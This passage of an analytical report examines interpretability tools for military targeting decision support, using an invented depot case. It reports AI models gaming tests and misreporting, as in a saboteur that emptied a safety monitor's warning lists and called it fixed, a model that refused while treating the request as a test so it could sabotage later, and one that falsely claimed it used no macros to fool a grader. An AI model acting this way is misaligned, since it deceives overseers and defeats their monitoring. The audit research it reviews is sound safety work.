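The computing is manageable for models of the sizes that researchers have tested:

- **Probes:** These add almost nothing to the cost of running the model.
- **Input attribution:** At Delaunay's timings for a model with 8 billion parameters that writes out its answer or reasoning, 32 runs for each of 430 files would occupy one graphics card for about 2 to 18 hours a day. A much larger model would need more cards.
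- **Verbalisers:** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training run for a model with 27 billion parameters came to 576 processor-hours. Repeating it for 24 versions would take about 13,800 hours, the equivalent of fewer than two processors running all year.

Larger commercial models would raise these figures, but their makers don't publish the sizes needed to calculate by how much. Labelling takes the same amount of work whatever the model's size. If analysts had to grade 1,800 written courses of action for each new version, at ten minutes each, they would spend 300 hours. For 24 versions a year, that is 7,200 hours, or about four people working full time to keep one probe for each model up to date.

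## Internal inspection in testing, monitoring and incident review

Labelling cases and refitting tools for every new version is worthwhile only if the findings change someone's decision. The University of York's *Interpretability requirements* identifies several occasions when people need to interpret a model, including verification, normal operation and accident investigation. Frequent updates add another, because people also need to compare versions. The table shows how each would apply to the depot case.

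| Use | Tools that fit | Possible finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval testing | Altered files with input attribution; an audit for hidden behaviour | One old site record can settle a classification | Approve, restrict or reject the system |
| Comparison of versions | The same files and attributions on both versions | The new version depends more heavily on report B | Switch, or keep the old version |
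| Live monitoring | A probe on every file, and slower tools on the few it flags | Alerts have doubled since Monday | Send files to an analyst, or suspend the system |
| Investigation after an error | An exact rerun, then attribution and causal tests | The system ignores the age of records | Fix the system and recheck similar buildings |

### Approval testing and the search for planted flaws

Altered files reveal only the faults that staff have thought to test for. A model might have a fault that nobody suspects, such as one an adversary planted. To learn whether an audit would find such a fault, researchers hide one in a model and ask investigators to look for it without telling them what it is.

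Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The investigators had to find the motive, which was to exploit known errors in the grading. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded.

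People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same task to AI agents, which start afresh on every attempt. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that sparse features helped these agents only when the researchers had trained the autoencoder on data that included the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked largely as a way to search that data, which military buyers rarely get.

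Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different agent and no training data. Anthropic reports that the agent found the motive 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". Sparse features pointed to the chocolate but not to the motive.

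This is the clearest case of internal access making a difference, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already located the signal. An autoencoder for a later layer revealed individual biases but not the motive. Staff looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to read. The agents still failed at least 85% of the time, and the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

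Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

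The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not need access to the model's internals. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A chat portal such as GenAI.mil probably would not allow plain-text continuation, so external testing also depends on the interface.

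Internal tools helped the agent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only when those models had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Pushing activations towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

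| Experiment | Without internal tools | With internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, hidden motive, no training data | Under 3% | 12–15% with a natural language autoencoder |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, flaw learned from documents, weaker training against confession | 40.2% in conversation | 46.9% on average |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, stronger training against confession | Ordinary conversation as the baseline | 3.5 to 3.8 points lower on average |

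A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Its sparse features referred to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents investigating it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that agents may use such evidence better as they improve, and the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not the most capable model available. Whether a tool helps also depends on the flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. All three internal tools helped it find racial bias, but steering the activations made it worse at finding age bias.

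Behaviour alone can be enough to reveal a flaw that a model does not hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, which the researcher used to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging thousands of results obscured them.

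When deciding whether to approve a model, staff should probably spend most of their effort on many varied tests and have people read the worst results. Interpretability tools can suggest where to look, and staff can confirm a suspected behaviour by making the model show it.

### Comparing two versions

Two versions can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose both classify the building as a depot.

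| Version | Probability with all five reports | Probability without report B | Score for report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| New | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

A test that compared only the labels would show no change, and the new version would look more certain. Attribution shows that the new version now depends on a three-year-old record. Staff could calculate attribution scores for a fixed set of a few hundred files and read the ones with the largest changes. If old records had become more influential across the set, staff could keep the old version or approve the new one only for files without such records.

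Two models' activations can be compared directly only if one model was made by further training the other, because activations in unrelated models do not correspond. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an agent compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. If a vendor retrains a public model on military data, staff could use this kind of comparison to check whether the training taught it anything outside the agreed subject.

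### Monitoring a system in use

Probes use little enough compute to run on every file. Natural language autoencoders use too much for that, so staff would run them only on files that something else had flagged.

An alert on one file leads to a decision about that file, such as sending it to an analyst. The number of alerts can also reveal a problem with the whole system. The invented probe described earlier raised 67 alerts per 1,000 recommendations, or about 29 a day at the Iran campaign's pace of 430 targets. If files were independent, the standard deviation of the daily count would be:

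√(430 × 0.067 × 0.933) = 5.2

A day with more than 45 alerts, three standard deviations above the average, would then be rare. Reports from one operation tend to resemble each other, so real counts would vary more, and staff should set the limit from several weeks of records. The count could jump because the vendor has changed the model, someone has rewritten the standing instructions, or a new unit writes its reports differently. Staff could rerun the fixed test files to check for the first two.

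Average alert rates can also hide a serious fault, as the sabotage audit showed. If a system misclassified three schools in a month, the daily alert count would hardly change. Staff therefore need to read the highest-scoring files even when the count looks normal.

### Investigating an error

Suppose troops enter the building and find a bakery's storeroom. Investigators have days, not minutes, so they can use the slower tools on this one case:

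1. They rerun the same model version on the stored input, instructions and settings, several times, to see whether the error returns.
2. They remove each report in turn and find that the classification depends on B.
3. They use a verbaliser or an attribution graph to suggest why, for instance that the model treats an old record as proof of present use.
4. They test the suggestion by changing B's date, and find that the classification stays the same.
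5. They search past recommendations for others that depended on an old site record.

The last step may be the most important, because it gives commanders a list of buildings to recheck before anyone acts. The findings also mean that the database's owner has to correct B, and the system's supplier has to correct how the system handles dates.

Inspecting a model's internals cannot establish whether the operator acted reasonably, because that depends on what the operator saw and had time to check. Investigators therefore need the displayed text and its timing as well as the model's activations.

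### The AI Forge research agenda

The US government treats much of this as unsolved. *AI Forge*, a June 2026 research agenda from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sets out 15 challenges for university teams. DARPA developed the programme with the National Science Foundation and worked closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agenda draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

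Five of the challenges concern interpretability:

- **Causes:** Many current methods show only that a feature mattered. Operators and auditors need to know which internal mechanism caused a decision and how it would behave under stress.
- **Long failures:** Researchers should trace errors that appear only after many interactions, without access to the model's internals, and keep verifiable records.
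- **Automation:** Software should produce explanations for different users at scale, because experts cannot write each one.
- **Agents:** Operators should be able to trace goals, plans, tool use and memory.
- **Scientific discovery:** Evaluators need ways to check the results of AI systems that surpass human experts.

In discussing automation, DARPA warns of "creating fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, and asks for continuous verification. This warning applies to both a model's own rationale and an activation verbaliser's output. In the depot case, verification could take fairly little computation. If an explanation included the claim that the classification did not depend on B, software could rerun the model without B and withhold the claim if the classification changed.

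The agenda is to be updated every six months, so the first update is due around December 2026. In October, DARPA's programme page reported nearly 130 responses to its request for information from universities but did not mention a revised version.

### From one answer to a sequence of actions

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next. The question becomes, in DARPA's words, "Why did the system take this sequence of actions?" An agent working on the depot might do the following.

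| Step | Action | What it leaves for later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the site database | Report B |
| 2 | Writes a working note | "Army warehouse" |
| 3 | Searches for army fuel reports | Reports D and E |
| 4 | Skips a request for new drone footage | Nothing |
| 5 | Recommends classifying the building as a depot | The recommendation |

As with a chain of thought that quotes B, deleting B at step 5 may not change the classification, because the note from step 2 still contains B's claim. Attribution would then give B a score close to zero even though B started the sequence. To measure B's effect, the tester has to remove it at step 1 and let the agent run again. The agent may then search for something else, so the tester has to repeat the experiment many times and compare how often it ends in "depot" with and without B.

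Step 4 is harder to explain because the problem is something the agent did not do. The final text might not mention the missing footage. Staff would need a record of the options the agent had at each step and a rule for when it must ask for new images.

Errors also accumulate across steps. If a tool explained each step correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would explain all five steps correctly about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Staff may do better to find the one step where a change alters the outcome and study only that step.

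A log of actions is often better evidence than the agent's closing summary. In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, a sabotaging agent had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It replaced the monitor's lists of warning signs with empty ones, so that the monitor could no longer detect them, and reported that the service was fixed. The logged edits were enough to reveal the sabotage without inspecting the model's internals.

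A model's activations can suggest a motive for its behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early Claude Mythos Preview that was told not to use macros, which are reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had not. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it meant the line to mislead an automated grader, although its written output never mentioned one. The code alone would have proved that the model broke the instruction. If tests confirmed the motive, staff would also have reason to distrust the model's other declarations.

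### Whether tested reliability is enough

Some of this work would be unnecessary if good test results were enough to justify relying on a system. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that for the people who deploy military AI, predicting its behaviour matters much more than having an explanation of it. Soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, and they can learn that without becoming engineers. Wood compares an opaque system to a combat dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind, but predicts its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who has never worked with it. On this view, explanations are useful mainly to designers and people who troubleshoot faults.

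Wood also thinks that explanations can do harm. One of his examples is a pair of similar heat maps for a picture of a dog, the first supposedly showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the second the evidence that it is a flute. Short explanations may omit the factor that matters, and full ones take too long to read in combat. Having explanations may also persuade commanders that anyone with general training can run the system.

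The depot case partly supports him. Tests on altered files could show that the system makes mistakes when site records are old. Operators could then simply check the date of every site record, without knowing why the model makes those mistakes. The planted-flaw experiments also give him some support, because the best tool in the broadest comparison used only what models wrote.

But much of Wood's argument concerns autonomous weapons, some of which act when nobody is there to read an explanation, whereas a decision-support system always has a reader. If tests show that 98% of its recommendations are sound, the operator still does not know whether its classification of a particular building is among the other 2%. A statement that the classification depends on report B is about that building and gives the operator something to check. Better tools might also fix poor or lengthy explanations,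 which Wood treats as design problems. They would not remove his main worry about systems that people oversee, which is that even good explanations may make close training with a particular system seem unnecessary.

But the comparison with a dog handler depends on long familiarity with one animal. Under a policy that allows a new model every few weeks, operators would keep having to get used to a different one. Frequent updates are therefore a problem for Wood's alternative as well as for probes.

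Another objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. DARPA says that capable agents can "game" evaluations in this way and that today's benchmarks do not credibly predict performance in operations. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, a model that researchers had trained to sabotage was asked to deploy a model without authorisation. It wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for real sabotage later, then refused. The example shows that a model can pass a test for a bad reason, though not that models without such training reason this way.

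Internal inspection does not settle whether a model behaves differently in tests either. Researchers using verbalisers have found signs that a model recognised a test without saying so, but a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and probes for recognition often respond to the layout of the text. Staff could instead hide files with planted faults among real ones and remove the resulting recommendations before anyone acts on them. If the system made many more mistakes on the hidden files than on similar files in an ordinary test, its test record would be a poor guide to its performance in operations.

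### An assurance case for the five reports

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, covers the ministry's development and use of AI. According to AGORA's policy database entry *JSP 936 V1.1*, the directive's five principles include both understanding and reliability, so a good test record alone would probably not satisfy the directive. Wood notes that the US Defense Department has also named explainability as a factor in developing and using AI systems.

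Assurance staff need a way to combine test results with what they learn from inspecting the inside of the model. *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes an assurance case as a logical structure for evidence about a system and how its makers developed it. The case has a top-level claim, such as "this headquarters can use the system to classify buildings from text reports", supported by narrower claims that each have their own evidence. An invented case for the five-report system might include the following claims.

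| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifications are right often enough | 900 exercise files with known answers | 98% right |
| The system discounts old site records | 200 files in which the record decides the answer, each run with a recent and an old date | Same classification in 184 files |
| The probe catches most flawed answers | 50 flawed answers from this version | 45 caught |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | Audit by people and agents | Nothing found |

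The second result contradicts its claim, so the staff cannot approve the system as it stands, even though the first result looks excellent. Attribution made the test possible by identifying the 200 files in which the site record mattered. A verbaliser's sentence about old records might have prompted the test, but it would not count as evidence in the case.

Staff could wait for the vendor to correct the model. They could also add ordinary software that holds back any site record more than a year old until an analyst confirms it, and they could test this filter without having to explain the model. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates UK military flying, lends some support to this approach. It warns that AI may present safety risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case, and says that it cannot yet prescribe solutions "without architectural mitigation", meaning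 safeguards in the design of the surrounding system.

The fourth result is the weakest. Under the earlier example's assumptions, including a 10% initial suspicion of a hidden fault, a clean audit with the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison would lower that suspicion to about 4.5%. At the 22.2% average success rate on their hardest models, suspicion would fall only to about 8%. The case should therefore state which behaviours the audit looked for and how often it found planted ones.

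The case also needs maintenance. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Defence AI Centre's practitioner handbook, which supports JSP 936, treats AI risks as changing over a system's life and needing continuous management. All four rows would need to be reviewed again for a new model version. The filter for old records would stay in place, because it does not depend on the model.

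## Showing internal readings to operators

Assurance staff can spend days on one disputed classification, but an operator working at the pace of the Iran campaign has minutes. The screen can therefore show only two or three facts from the tools, and most operators won't know how a probe or an autoencoder works. They will probably read those facts as statements about the target, as they do other military information.

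### Four readings of the same building

Suppose each tool gave its simplest report on the depot classification, in the version of the case where the word "warehouse" in report B determined the answer.

| Tool | What the screen might show | Sound conclusion | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Report B in dark shading, the other four in pale | The classification depends on B, so open B | B is the best evidence and the pale reports don't matter |
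| Probe | "0.73" beside the recommendation | Files like this have had more flaws than usual, so check it | The system is 73% sure that this is a depot |
| Sparse features | "Army storage site", "trucks at night" | The model's computation may have involved ideas like these | The system has found an army storage site |
| Activation verbaliser | "The army still uses the building" | The model may be assuming this, so test it | Another source confirms present use |

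The shading could steer an operator away from the best evidence. Report A, last week's drone footage, is the only recent observation of the building itself, but it would appear in pale shading because the model hardly used it. The operator needs to know both that the model relied on B and that A is the more useful report, and the shading shows only the first.

An operator who sees a probe score of 0.73 could take it as support for the recommendation if they don't know that the probe looks for flaws. Even an operator who knows this might read the score as a 73% chance of a flaw, which would be wrong unless staff had calibrated it.

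Feature labels and generated sentences cause a different kind of mistake. They describe the model, but operators can read them as describing the building. On a targeting screen, the label "Army storage site" looks like a detection. The sentence "The army still uses the building" could be mistaken for a line from an intelligence summary, and a hurried operator might count it as a sixth report.

Showing all four readings together would make this worse. The shading, the feature label and the sentence could all result from the model's response to one word in report B, but an operator would see three tools pointing to army storage. The tools share a source, just as reports D and E share an informant, so their agreement is weak evidence about the building.

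### What soldiers do with an AI recommendation

Much of the writing on military AI assumes that operators will approve whatever the machine recommends, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to follow advice because a machine produced it. A display that corrects for one could aggravate the other, so designers need to know which is more common among its users.

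*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, is the largest military study of the question. It ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system's interface. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion.

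Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. He calls this a single study with clear limitations. Neither his essay nor the study's abstract gives the size of the differences.

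The experiment's explanation features appear to have described the inputs to the recommendation, not the model's activations. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, describes three points of source data for each strike. That is closer to showing an operator the reports about the building than to showing a probe score. So the experiment supports displaying sources but has little bearing on readings from inside a model.

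The study also measured acceptance. Shereshevsky's account concerns willingness to approve strikes, which can rise for good and bad recommendations alike. The abstract claims that explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", but that does not establish that participants rejected more of the bad recommendations. In a hypothetical trial that illustrates the difference, operators judge 200 recommendations, 100 sound and 100 flawed, with no explanation or with one of two displays.

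| Display | Sound ones accepted | Flawed ones accepted | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 40 | 110 | 130 |
| Persuasive display | 85 | 55 | 140 | 130 |
| Useful display | 75 | 20 | 95 | 155 |

The persuasive display closes the gap in trust without improving decisions on balance. The useful display leads operators to accept fewer recommendations, so a study that recorded only approvals would wrongly favour the persuasive one.

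Shereshevsky's larger worry is that decision-support systems will weaken restraint, since the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. To illustrate, he compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If explanations mainly make operators readier to approve recommendations, they would weaken restraint further, and this would matter more at such a high volume.

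Another commenter on Schneier's post objected to the Israeli result on the grounds that people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. The commenter pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Lauren Kahn and her colleagues at Georgetown, the University of Pennsylvania and West Point write that the early accounts of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. Whether or not the reports are accurate, an experiment without a queue of hundreds of targets can't rule out that tired operators behave differently.

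### West Point cadets and Australian trainees

The West Point study used a task with right answers, so it could distinguish good decisions from mere acceptance of a recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Usually, the screen then showed a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

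The comparison group for the cadets was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from nine countries and had done the same task in 2022, three years before the cadets. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
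| Counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the fairer measure of automation bias, because the second row also counts trials in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Adjusting for practice scores matters because cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would give, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment.

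The figures for rejecting right advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice:

236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524

That nearly matches the 516 trials in the table, so the table seems to include trials in which the cadet and the system agreed from the start. A cadet who was right, got correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Cadets may still be more averse than gullible, but these numbers don't establish it.

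Rejecting good advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, by their account, the crew rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after reading that their adviser had undergone extensive testing as they did after reading that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the effect of testing as good calibration, since people should give more weight to a well-tested source. But the experiment randomized whether the advice was right, so the tested adviser was no more accurate. A line on a targeting screen about a probe's record could influence operators in the same way, so someone has to keep it accurate.

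Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI labels had no detectable effect in a simulation at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). In the simulation, 81 trainee officers controlled a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had boxes around objects with labels like those of a commercial recognition system, and some of the labels were wrong.

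Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on trainees' chance of making the correct decision. In one set of clips, trainees made many more mistakes when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, and the labels didn't prevent these mistakes as intended. The margins of error don't rule out modest effects, and the researchers had warned trainees that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore them.

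Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit their conclusion in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* to fairly simple situations in which people trust what they can see. The depot operator, by contrast, has five texts and cannot see the building. The same limit applies to the West Point figures for the easier rounds, where the cadet could check the aircraft against the guide. Both studies probably understate how much an operator would rely on a system whose answer is hard to verify.

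### Explanations that few people have tested on users

None of these experiments showed participants a probe score, a list of sparse features or a sentence from an activation verbaliser. The case for giving such readings to operators therefore depends on evidence about how people use other kinds of explanation, and researchers seldom test those on people either.

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, searched the literature with a professional librarian. Of 18,254 papers with keywords about explaining or interpreting AI, 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 (0.7%) had carried out some kind of human study. This percentage is a little unfair to the field, because a paper can contain the keywords without claiming to help a user,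 and the search may have missed studies that described their participants in other terms. Even if it missed nine studies in ten, the share would still be only about 7%.

DARPA's explainable-AI programme, which began in 2017, was an early attempt to do better. Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), listed the questions that a user needs answered, including "Why not something else?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes evaluations that measured users' understanding, trust and task performance. Measuring these separately was sensible, since the persuasive display in the invented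 trial would have scored well on trust but shown no gain in performance.

One team's experiments suggest why good explanations are hard to find by design alone. The team compared four combinations of two kinds of explanation, one highlighting what the AI had attended to and the other breaking down the reward it expected. Some combinations had clear strengths, but none was best overall. The researchers noticed that participants were spending much of their effort working out how to judge the AI, so they built a method into the display, modelled on the after-action review that soldiers hold after an exercise. The equivalent for the depot would be a fixed order of checks that operators learn in training, so that they don't have to invent one when they have only three minutes.

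MIT Lincoln Laboratory has a project with the US Air Force on explanations for decision support, including screens for assessing cyber vulnerabilities. The project page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, says that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy" and calls for explanations that match human perception and expectations. These two concerns can conflict, because an explanation that always matched an officer's expectations would be plausible whether or not it was faithful. A reading such as "The word 'warehouse' settled it" is worth showing because operators would not expect it.

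### A screen for the five reports

Kahn and colleagues cite research in which designs that made users verify the output themselves protected best against automation bias. Explanations that were too simple, or that demanded too much thought, could increase misplaced trust. A display based on that finding would use its few lines for things the operator can check and leave out feature lists, generated sentences and raw scores. A display for the depot might look like this:

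| Line on the screen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Suggested classification: supply depot | The model's answer |
| This suggestion depends on report B. Without B, the system does not suggest a depot. | Rerunning the model with each report removed |
| Report B, three years old: "army warehouse" [open] | Quoted from the report, with its date |
| Newest report: A, last week, trucks at the loading bay on four nights [open] | Dates in the file |
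| Reports D and E rely on the same informant | Source records, where they name the informant |
| Alert: check before use (wording below) | The probe |
| Not established: who uses the building now | Set by assurance staff for all classifications that rest on a site record |

Only two of these lines depend on a tool that analyses the model. Ordinary software can produce the line about D and E if the reports identify their sources. If the headquarters digest leaves out its informant, neither the software nor the operator can connect D and E. The line about A puts the newest evidence beside the evidence that the model used, to correct the mistake that shading encourages.

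The display quotes report B word for word, because Hong and Roth found that a fluent rewriting of the evidence lost most of its value. It omits the model's stated confidence and shows the model's own rationale only when the operator presses a button. An operator who read the rationale first would see a persuasive argument about five agreeing reports before the line about B, which would then have to counter that argument.

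The alert is the hardest line to write. On the invented figures used earlier, 18 of every 67 alerts are right, or 27%. An operator told only "possible error" may assume the classification is wrong. An operator told "27%" may conclude that it is probably fine and carry on. Both would be misusing the same number, and the second mistake is worse when the next step is a strike. The wording could be:

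> **Check before use.** Reviewers found 18 of the last 67 flagged classifications flawed and 49 sound. The alert does not show what is wrong. Open report B and confirm who uses the building now.

The counts show the operator that most alerts are false but many aren't. "Reviewers found" is more accurate than "there were" because the reviewers may have made mistakes. The probe doesn't read B's date and may have reacted to something else, so the third sentence discourages the operator from treating B's age as the flaw it detected. The final instruction matters most because it gives the operator the same task whether or not the odds seem alarming, so they don't have to decide what 27% means.

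Screens that show no alert also need careful design. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a user does nothing because the machine gave no warning. Their experiment could measure only errors of commission. A green tick or the word "cleared" would invite errors of omission. Leaving the space blank is better, provided that the lines about B and the unverified present use appear on every screen, so that the operator has the same reason to open B with or without an alert.

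The counts describe only one version of the model on one headquarters' files, and West Point cadets responded to a claim about testing even though it did not indicate accuracy. After a model update, the line should therefore read "No record yet for this version" until staff have retested the probe.

### Three places for a reading to go

Assurance staff could show readings directly to operators, give the readings to a trained specialist who advises operators, or use them only to hold back a recommendation until an analyst has looked at it. The table compares these arrangements for the probe described earlier, which raises 67 alerts per 1,000 recommendations.

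| Arrangement | What the operator sees | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings go to the operator | The screen above, with the alert | No delay; the person deciding has the information | Each operator must interpret it under time pressure |
| Readings go to a specialist | A short message from the specialist | The specialist can rerun the model and learn how alerts turn out | Needs someone on duty at all hours |
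| Readings trigger a hold | Nothing until an analyst releases the recommendation | Nobody can misread or ignore the alert | Released recommendations may look fully checked |

The hold is more practical given the time available. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each of the probe's 29 or so alerts a day, the work would take just under five hours, compared with about 72 hours to check all 430 of a day's recommendations. A hold could also work at a much faster pace. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the Air Force's "Dragon" initiative aims at 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each. No operator could read the screen above in that time. At that pace the probe would raise 67 alerts an hour, and checking them would keep about 11 analysts constantly busy, which is a lot of people but at least possible.

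A hold also works when operators are tempted to ignore alerts. If operators who saw the alerts dismissed half of them as probable false alarms, at the same rate for flawed and sound recommendations, nine of the 18 flagged flawed recommendations would go ahead, along with the two that the probe missed. With a hold, only those two would go ahead, if the analysts recognised every flaw they looked at. The hold would also delay 49 sound recommendations in every 1,000. Commanders waiting for those could press staff to raise the threshold, so someone outside their chain of command should set it.

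But a hold can only give operators a reason to refuse or delay a recommendation, not to act on one. If the probe misses one flaw in ten, the absence of a hold would be a poor defence for a commander who must later justify relying on the depot classification. Operators would still need to know which reports the recommendation depends on.

A specialist would learn what false alarms look like much sooner than individual operators would, but only if someone reports back on how each case turned out. At 29 alerts a day, one specialist desk would see about 870 in a month, of which about 234 would be real flaws. If 20 operators shared the same alerts, each would see about 44, including about 12 real flaws. A specialist could also have time to test the generated sentences that are risky to show an operator.

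In the Israeli experiment, Shereshevsky and his colleagues found people more willing to approve strikes on a human officer's word than on a system's, but the West Point cadets hardly distinguished between the two. If the Israeli result applies, a specialist who said "looks fine" could be more persuasive than any score, even if the specialist had checked little. The specialist should therefore report what they did, for example "I checked the lease, and the army left last year", without an overall verdict. "I found no fault in the model" would be an especially bad message, since the operator would probably take it to mean that the building is a depot.

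These arrangements can work together because each suits a different tool. The sensible way to start is to let a probe hold recommendations back, show operators the report that the answer depends on, and keep feature lists and generated sentences with specialists. That is a judgment based on how the tools fail, and an exercise could test it. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the project behind the Israeli study set out to have military personnel judge target intelligence from AI or from human analysts. A similar trial could use files with planted faults, assign operators at random to one of the three arrangements or to no readings, and record how many sound and how many flawed recommendations they accept and how long they take.

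It wouldn't have to be large. Suppose operators without readings accept 40% of flawed recommendations and a good arrangement cuts this to 20%. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting that difference gives the number of flawed cases that each group must judge:

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² = 78

Four groups would need about 310 judgments of flawed cases in total, or four from each of 80 operators. The true number would be higher because one person's decisions tend to be similar, and detecting a smaller improvement would take many more judgments. But about 80 trainees took part in the Australian simulation.
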